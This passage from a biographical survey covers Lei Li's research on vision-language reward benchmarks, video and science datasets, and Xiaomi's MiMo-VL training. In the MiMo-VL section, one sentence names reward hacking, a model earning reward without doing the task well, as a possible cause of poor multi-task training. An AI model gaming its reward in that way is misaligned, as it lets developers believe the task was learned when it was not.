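Li and colleagues infer that voting helps only the more capable models. Simple arithmetic suggests that the difficulty of the pairs also matters. If a judge picks the right answer to a pair 60% of the time, independently on each try, a majority of five votes will be right 68% of the time. At 40%, the majority will be right only 32% of the time. Voting amplifies a judge's usual answer, right or wrong, and this benchmark consists largely of pairs that weaker models usually get wrong. The same models might gain from voting on ordinary pairs.

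The other method was critic training, which means fine-tuning a model on examples of good judging. The team tested two versions of LLaVA-Critic, which other researchers had trained from LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The version that scores each answer separately beat that base model by 14.7 points, and the version that compares the two answers directly beat it by 9.2. The first was better at hallucination, while the second reached 60.0% on reasoning. Despite these large gains, the better version reached only 52.9% overall, barely above guessing. The results cover only the pairs for which the team could extract a score from the model's output.

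### Usefulness in choosing answers

Li and colleagues tested whether judges that score higher on the benchmark also pick better answers in practice. They used best-of-N sampling, with Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B each writing eight answers to every MMMU-Pro question and each of six judges picking one answer per question from each model's set. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Across the six judges, the correlation between benchmark score and improvement in accuracy was 0.946 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

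The correlation of 0.914 was calculated from only six judges, and the usual formula gives it a 95% confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.99. Some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs also come from MMMU-Pro, and a judge that can solve those questions will recognise the right answers. The correlation may therefore partly reflect the judges' general ability to solve such problems.

Later evidence is mixed on whether VL-RewardBench scores predict how well a reward model chooses answers. In *DT2IT-MRM* (April 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used three trained reward models to choose among four answers for three vision-language models on three tests, for a total of nine comparisons. Their own reward model had the highest VL-RewardBench score of the three and gave the best result every time. The other two finished in the order of their benchmark scores in eight of the nine.

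In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026), Yueying Li, Jingxuan Fan and colleagues found no such pattern. They built small scorers on top of the Qwen3-VL models, which they left unchanged, and trained them to prefer real captions to altered copies in which, for example, a red fence had become blue. When choosing among 16 answers on a set of hard questions, the scorer built on a 2-billion-parameter model beat the one built on an 8-billion-parameter model by 3.6 points, although its VL-RewardBench score was lower (66.9% against 68.2%).

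They trained another scorer on a vision-language model's own right and wrong answers, and it scored even lower on VL-RewardBench, at 61.5%. But when it chose the captions, the share mentioning objects that weren't in the image fell by 5.1 points, while the scorers trained on altered captions brought no improvement. The comparison somewhat favours the new scorer, because the measure used to grade the captions also provided labels for its training.

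These results do not directly contradict the original finding, because Lei Li's team tested judges that answer in words and whose scores were much further apart. A large difference on VL-RewardBench probably indicates a more useful judge, but a difference of a few points may not. Yueying Li and colleagues advise developers to test a reward model on answers from the model they plan to use. Lei Li's team does not seem to have published a reply.

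### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Scores rose quickly after the benchmark came out, mostly because researchers began training reward models for images. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) presented a 7-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4o's macro average in January 2025, and *BaseReward* (2025) reported over 80% in September. Several more models followed in spring 2026, including those in *Rationale Matters* (2026), *Learning What Matters*, *DT2IT-MRM* and *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The last scores several answers in one pass instead of one at a time, making it up to 3.9 times faster with four answers.

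| Judge | Type | Overall | Macro average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | General model | – | 75.0 | Yang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model | – | 70.5 | Yang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General model | – | 68.6 | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 70.2 | 67.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | Reward model, 7B | 65.8 | 70.0 | *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* |
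| VL-MDR | Reward model, 7B | 73.1 | 71.8 | *Learning What Matters* |
| Proxy-GRM | Trained judge | 75.2 | – | *Rationale Matters* |
| BaseReward | Reward model, 7B | 82.2 | 80.9 | *BaseReward* |
| Molmo2-4B reward model | Reward model, 4B | – | 82.2 | Yang and colleagues |
| DT2IT-MRM | Reward model, 8B | 83.5 | 77.0 | Zhang and colleagues |

DT2IT-MRM has the highest overall score here, and the Molmo2 model has the highest macro average. None of these papers includes results for the strongest general models of late 2026, which may well do better than GPT-5.

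Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues report a macro average of 66.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Zhang and colleagues report 49.5%. Differences in prompts and in how researchers extract the verdict may explain the gap. Later papers also count 1,247 pairs instead of 1,250.

Zhang and colleagues dispute two earlier results, including one from *R1-Reward* (2025). That paper presented a judge that reasons before it answers and reported a macro average of 71.4%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper's evaluation always showed the correct answer first, so position bias could have raised the score. They retested the released model and got 46.6%. Yang and colleagues nevertheless repeat the 71.4% figure in their comparison.

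They also object, correctly, that BaseReward's group scores do not match its overall score. The group scores of 68.6%, 92.2% and 81.8% imply an overall accuracy of about 86%, not the reported 82.2%. Any of the four numbers could be wrong, and outsiders cannot check because the model is not public.

A further doubt is that most of the benchmark's pairs come from public datasets that developers also use to train reward models. Zhang and colleagues trained on four of the five source datasets but removed samples that overlapped with the benchmarks. Yang and colleagues also trained on four of them and do not mention removing overlaps. Even without shared pairs, a model may learn how a dataset's makers produced its bad answers, as the reward models trained on POVID did.

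An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that reward models score higher on a benchmark when they are trained on data from one of its sources. A model trained only on RLAIF-V, one of VL-RewardBench's sources, scored 77.9% on that benchmark. One trained only on MM-RLHF, which is not a source, scored 51.2%, but it reached 94.7% on a small benchmark from the team that made MM-RLHF. This overlap does not fully explain high scores, because the largest scorer that Yueying Li and colleagues built reached 81.0% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs without being trained on any of the benchmark's prompts.

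The newer scores also show a change in which tasks are hardest for judges. DT2IT-MRM gets 91.3% of the hallucination pairs right, 76.7% of the reasoning pairs and only 63.0% of the general ones. Perception may have been the main bottleneck in 2024, but it no longer is for reward models trained on this kind of data.

### Multimodal RewardBench and its successors

Meta released a larger benchmark, *Multimodal RewardBench*, three months after VL-RewardBench. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) collected 5,211 pairs of answers in six areas: correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images. They paid experts, including specialists in each of 30 college subjects, $250 an hour to label the longer answers. They relied on existing solutions for the shorter answers and the code.

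They also controlled for style more strictly in the knowledge and mathematics pairs. One model wrote ten answers to a question, and the team paired a right answer with a wrong one, so a judge could not choose correctly by recognising which model wrote better. Experts then rejected about 40% of the remaining samples because their correct answers relied on faulty reasoning.

The best judges on Meta's benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72%. Claude had scored 55.3% on VL-RewardBench. The gap is larger for Qwen2-VL-72B, which scored 39.5% on VL-RewardBench but which Zhang and colleagues list at 70.9% on Meta's benchmark. The two benchmarks cover different tasks, but much of the difference is probably because Meta's team did not select pairs that other judges had gotten wrong.

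Yasunaga and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks, including VL-RewardBench, for covering only general questions about images and for lacking expert labels. The criticism about labels is fair, since graduate students on its team checked VL-RewardBench themselves. VL-RewardBench also has no safety section, but it goes beyond general questions to test knowledge and mathematics, and it shares a source, MMMU-Pro, with Meta's benchmark.

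The safety section of Meta's benchmark also has a weakness. Many of its questions ask for a judgment about a person from a photo, such as whether the person is rich, and the correct answer is always "unclear". Yueying Li and colleagues found that two of their scorers got 99.8% and 18.7% on the released safety pairs, depending largely on whether the scorer favoured longer or shorter answers.

By 2026 DT2IT-MRM had reached 79.3% on Meta's benchmark, and *Rationale Matters* reported 85.6%. The benchmarks rank models differently. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.5 points on VL-RewardBench but trailed it by 17.8 points on Meta's benchmark.

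Newer benchmarks test judges on other kinds of output. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, published at CVPR 2026, covers answers that mix text and images. Like VL-RewardBench, it uses a group of models to filter the answer pairs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score between 66% and 75%, and people score above 90%. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark in which the judge must pick the best of four answers about a video. Their reward model picked correctly 50.7% of the time and GPT-5 50.1%, compared with 25% for guessing.

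## Video and science datasets, and model building at Reka and Xiaomi, 2023 to 2026

Alongside his work on preferences and judges, Li built datasets to train or test models' understanding of scientific figures and video. He also helped build commercial models, as an intern at the start-up Reka AI and then at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi.

### Scientific figures

In early 2024, open vision-language models handled everyday photographs much better than plots and geometric diagrams, and there was little data for training them on such figures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) built Multimodal ArXiv from the figures in research papers. One part, ArXivCap, has 6.4 million images and 3.9 million captions from 572,000 papers in 32 fields. The other, ArXivQA, has 100,000 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4V wrote about some 32,000 of the images.

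The team trained Qwen-VL-Chat, also the base model for Silkie, on both parts. Its accuracy on 478 questions from MathVista rose from 40.0% to 50.4%. ArXivQA alone raised it to 50.2%, while the captions alone lowered it to 36.2%. With ArXivQA, accuracy rose from 19.1% to 34.0% on geometry and from 46.7% to 70.0% on textbook questions. Accuracy on questions about charts fell from 48.3% to 44.8%, although the dataset is made of figures. Li and colleagues attribute this to the test's charts, most of which are synthetic and unlike those in real papers.

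Some of GPT-4V's answers are probably wrong. The team's filter removed questions that lacked options or an explanation, but it did not check the answers. When four authors tried a sample of 100 questions, they agreed with GPT-4V on 80% of them. Some of the disagreement may reflect their unfamiliarity with some fields, since agreement was 88.2% on the 17 computer science questions.

### Video benchmarks

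Li also worked on two tests of whether models follow changes over time or just recognise what is in a single frame. *VITATECS* (2023) pairs the true description of a video with one altered in only one aspect of time. *TempCompass* (2024) alters the videos instead, so that clips with the same content differ in, for example, speed or direction.

*Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), with Li as fourth author, is a broader test of video understanding. It uses 900 YouTube videos that last from 11 seconds to an hour and total 254 hours. Annotators watched each video and wrote three four-option questions about it, 2,700 in all. Different annotators then checked the questions, and the team sent back any that Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer without the video.

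Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, scoring 75.0% without subtitles and 81.3% with them. GPT-4o scored 71.9% without subtitles, and the best open model, the 34-billion-parameter VILA-1.5, scored 59.0%. All the models did worse on long videos. Gemini's accuracy fell from 81.7% on videos under two minutes to 67.4% on those over half an hour. Some of the differences between models may reflect how many frames each model received, since Gemini received one for every second or two of video, GPT-4o received 384 and GPT-4V only 10.

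Researchers still use the benchmark, for instance in *OmniVideo-R1* (2026), and scores have risen. Xiaomi's MiMo-VL, an open model with only 7 billion parameters, scores over 70%, according to Li's CV of February 2026. This is within about five points of the best result from 2024, and the strongest models of 2026 probably score well above that result.

### Teaching video models about time with text

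Video models often get the order of events wrong. In a typical model, a vision encoder converts frames into numerical features, and a language model uses these to answer questions about the video. In *Temporal Reasoning Transfer from Text to Video*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) traced much of the ordering problem to the language model. Most researchers had blamed the way the models encode video.

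To find the weak part, the team made simple videos. Some joined clips of, say, a person, a cat and a flower in different orders, and others showed a picture growing brighter or darker. Two video models, LongVA-7B and VILA-8B, struggled to reach 70% on multiple-choice questions about them. The team then tested the two parts separately:

- For the encoder, they trained a small classifier to tell the videos apart from the encoded features alone. It was right more than 90% of the time in most cases, so the features did contain the information about time.
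- For the language model, they replaced the frames with written descriptions from GPT-4o and asked the same questions. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter language models made many mistakes, and on gradual changes they did no better than guessing. Models with over 70 billion parameters did much better, so the descriptions were good enough to answer from.

The test with written descriptions is the stronger evidence. The classifier was trained specifically to make these distinctions, so its success does not prove that a language model could use the same features.

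If the weakness is in the language model, text alone might correct it. The team therefore strung image captions together as if each one described a frame, and made four types of question about them:

- **Order.** The model reads several captions and puts shuffled sentences or phrases from them back in the right order.
- **Change.** GPT-4 Turbo rewrites a caption with one detail altered, such as a colour or a posture, and the model says what changed.
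- **Referring.** Three similar captions stand at the beginning, middle and end, and the model answers a question about one of those points.
- **Grounding.** The model says at which point a statement, such as "the coins are black", is true.

The team inserted unrelated captions, usually a hundred or more, between the relevant ones, so that the model had to find the relevant ones.

This training, which used no video, raised LongVA-7B's score on TempCompass from 55.9% to 61.2%. ShareGPT4Video-8B, which was trained on 28,000 videos, scored 59.4%. The gain came mostly from questions about order (54.3% to 65.9%) and changing attributes (51.7% to 68.1%). Accuracy on questions about speed stayed at about 42%, perhaps because a list of captions does not show how fast anything moves. Training on grounding questions alone lowered the overall score to 41.0%.

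For broader tests, the team mixed the text with LongVA's original image data to preserve the model's visual ability. Accuracy rose from 37.3% to 49.7% on Video-MME's temporal reasoning questions and from 52.6% to 55.0% on the whole benchmark. On MLVU, another long-video benchmark, the score rose only from 56.4% to 58.1%. The paper compares this result with a control model trained further on the image data alone, whose MLVU score fell to 31.7%. That control is hard to trust, because its Video-MME score fell by less than half a point.

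The method may help larger models less. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may be too easy for advanced language models, and the largest models they tested already did well on the written descriptions.

### Reka AI

Li interned at Reka from July 2023 to December 2024, while also working on VLFeedback and VL-RewardBench. His mentors were Dani Yogatama and Qi Liu, his PhD supervisor.

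*Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (Ormazabal, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes three models that Reka trained from scratch to handle text, images, video and audio. Li is 12th of 25 authors, but they are listed alphabetically by first name, so the position does not indicate how much Li contributed. The list also includes Zhihui Xie and Yuqi Wang, who were co-first authors with Li on VLFeedback and Multimodal ArXiv.

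Reka relied on models as judges, the subject of much of Li's own research. It used Reka Core, the largest of its three models, to score answers from 1 to 100 against a reference answer. The resulting ranking matched the human raters' ranking, except that Reka Flash and Claude 3 Opus, which were almost level, swapped places. Reka also used its own models as reward models in reinforcement learning.

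A month later the company released *Vibe-Eval* (Padlewski, Bain and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 269 questions about images, each with a reference answer written by a person. Li is 17th of the paper's 22 authors. The list is not alphabetical and marks only the first two as equal contributors, so Li probably had a supporting role.

For the 100 hardest questions, the team chose ones that Reka Core had failed. As the team points out, this put Reka Core at a disadvantage. It scored 38.2% on these questions, below the smaller Reka Flash at 39.2%. The selection of pairs for VL-RewardBench later put Qwen2-VL-7B at a similar disadvantage.

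Reka Core also served as Vibe-Eval's judge, rating answers from 1 to 5 without seeing the image. It agreed with human raters on 94.2% of comparisons between models on the normal questions and 97.2% on the hard ones. These figures exclude ties, which the judge's ratings produced in about four-fifths of comparisons, so they cover only the minority of cases where one answer was clearly better.

### Xiaomi and MiMo-VL

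Li's CV lists a job at Xiaomi from January 2025, as a multimodal research engineer in the company's LLM Core team. According to the CV, Li "co-led" the development and release of MiMo-VL, an open vision-language model. Li's home page does not mention Xiaomi.

The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists Li as one of 19 core contributors, in reverse alphabetical order by first name, and identifies no leaders. This supports a central role for Li but neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that he was a co-leader. Several of the other core contributors had already written papers with him, including Yifan Song (VL-RewardBench), Shuhuai Ren (Video-MME) and Dawei Zhu (the paper on unfair judges).

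After training MiMo-VL on 2.4 trillion tokens of text, images and video, the team improved it with reinforcement learning that mixed two sources of reward. For some tasks, a program can check the answer by a fixed rule:

- In mathematics and science, the program compares the final answer with the known one.
- In counting, it compares the model's number with the correct number.
- When the model must point to an object, it checks whether the point falls inside the correct box.
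- When the model must find a moment in a video, it divides the overlap between the predicted and correct intervals by the total time they cover. If the event runs from 0:10 to 0:20 and the model answers 0:15 to 0:25, the reward is 5/15, or 0.33.

For open-ended requests, the reward came from two reward models, one for text and one for requests with images. An advanced vision-language model, which the report does not name, compared answers from MiMo-VL and other models in pairs. The report calls this part of the training reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it is AI feedback because a model, not people, ranked the answers. It therefore carries the same risk of inherited bias as VLFeedback.

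During training, software sends each answer to the right rule or reward model, and every reward is on a scale from 0 to 1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and the training algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the rewards. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of four answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an $A_i$ of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. The team removed visual reasoning problems that MiMo-VL already solved more than 90%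 of the time.

The algorithm is a variant of GRPO that updates the model once on each batch of answers before collecting new ones, so the model always learns from its current behaviour. In a test on text problems, this variant kept improving with more data, while standard GRPO levelled off after about 20,000 samples.

The table shows some of MiMo-VL's scores before and after reinforcement learning.

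| Benchmark | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charades-STA | Finding a moment in a video | 38.5 | 50.0 |
| Vibe-Eval | Open questions about images | 47.2 | 54.7 |
| CountBench | Counting objects | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| MathVision | Mathematics with images | 57.9 | 60.4 |
| VL-RewardBench | Judging answers | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | 66.9 | 67.4 |
| Video-MMMU | Learning from educational videos | 53.1 | 43.3 |

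Most scores rose, and some of the largest gains were on tasks similar to those in the training. But the Video-MMMU score fell by almost ten points, which is hard to reconcile with the report's description of the improvements as comprehensive. The finished model matched GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench.

The Xiaomi team also found that the tasks interfered with one another, and mixed training struggled to match reinforcement learning on a single task. The team mainly suspected answer length, because reasoning problems encouraged longer chains of thought while counting and locating objects encouraged shorter ones. Differences in difficulty and reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task well, may also have contributed. The team had not settled on a cause. It reported no scores for the single-task runs, so the size of the loss is unknown.

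Li's CV lists scores above 70 for MiMo-VL on both MMMU and Video-MME, while the original report lists 66.7 and 67.4. The CV probably refers to an updated version, 2508, which appears to date from August 2025. The *Xiaomi MiMo-VL-Miloco Technical Report* (2025) describes a model for home use built on that version. Its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) for recognising when someone is watching television, for example, is 98.3, up from 86.0.

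Xiaomi has continued to release models that work with images, including MiMo-V2.5 in June 2026 and the model described in the *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) in October. It is unclear whether Li worked on any of these. Li's CV, which predates both 2026 releases, mentions only MiMo-VL.

### Papers and position in 2026

The ACL Anthology page for Lei Li lists three papers from 2026. *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection*, at ACL, examines how to give a vision-language model a new skill by merging it with a specialised text model. Merging generally worked for following instructions and transfer between languages, but not for mathematical reasoning.

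In *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (EMNLP 2026), Li and his coauthors reduce the computation that vision encoders need. An encoder usually compares every part of an image with every other part, a method called full attention. Their hybrid design needs 6.5 times less computation for this step and scores within about 0.5 points of full attention on image tests. Attention is only part of the encoder's work, so its total running time fell by less, 13.5% at a resolution of 896 by 896 pixels. In the Anthology's version of the abstract, Li and his coauthors make the stronger claim that the hybrid "matches" full attention.

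The other EMNLP paper, *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the conference's Findings volume, with Li as third author. It is about AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. People rarely tell an agent everything at the start, and 75.9% of the 16,000 real sessions the researchers analysed had more than one message from the user. The researchers had a language model play users who reveal their needs gradually and correct the agent's mistakes, then trained agents on about 6,300 of these conversations. On a new benchmark of 138 tasks, the overall score rose by 4.1% for Qwen3.5-27B and by 15.7% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. The benchmark's users were also simulated, so the result does not show how much real users would benefit.

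*PersonaForge* lists only HKU as Li's affiliation, but this is not good evidence that Li has left Xiaomi, because four other core contributors to MiMo-VL also appear on the paper with only a university affiliation. In February 2026 Li's CV listed both the PhD and the Xiaomi job as current, and as of December 2026 there is no public sign that Li has finished the degree or changed employer.

### Awards and public statements

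Li received an Outstanding Area Chair award at EMNLP in November 2025. Area chairs oversee the review of submitted papers, which Li has done since 2024 for ACL Rolling Review, the system that handles submissions to the field's main conferences.

In January 2026 Li won one of the first Tencent Project Up scholarships. His CV lists it as the Tencent Qingyun Scholarship, and a notice from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's computer science department gives both the English and Chinese names. Zhou (2026) reported in the China Daily article *4 HK students among 15 honored by Tencent for outstanding AI research* that the 15 winners came from nearly 400 applicants. Each received 200,000 yuan in cash and 300,000 yuan worth of cloud computing, about $72,000 in total.

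Li has made few public statements outside research papers, and none of the known ones is about AI risk or governance. In the China Daily article, Li said the money would help with travel to conferences, for which university support is limited. The invited talks Li lists are about Li's own papers, including one on VLFeedback for the Chinese series AI TIME in October 2024.
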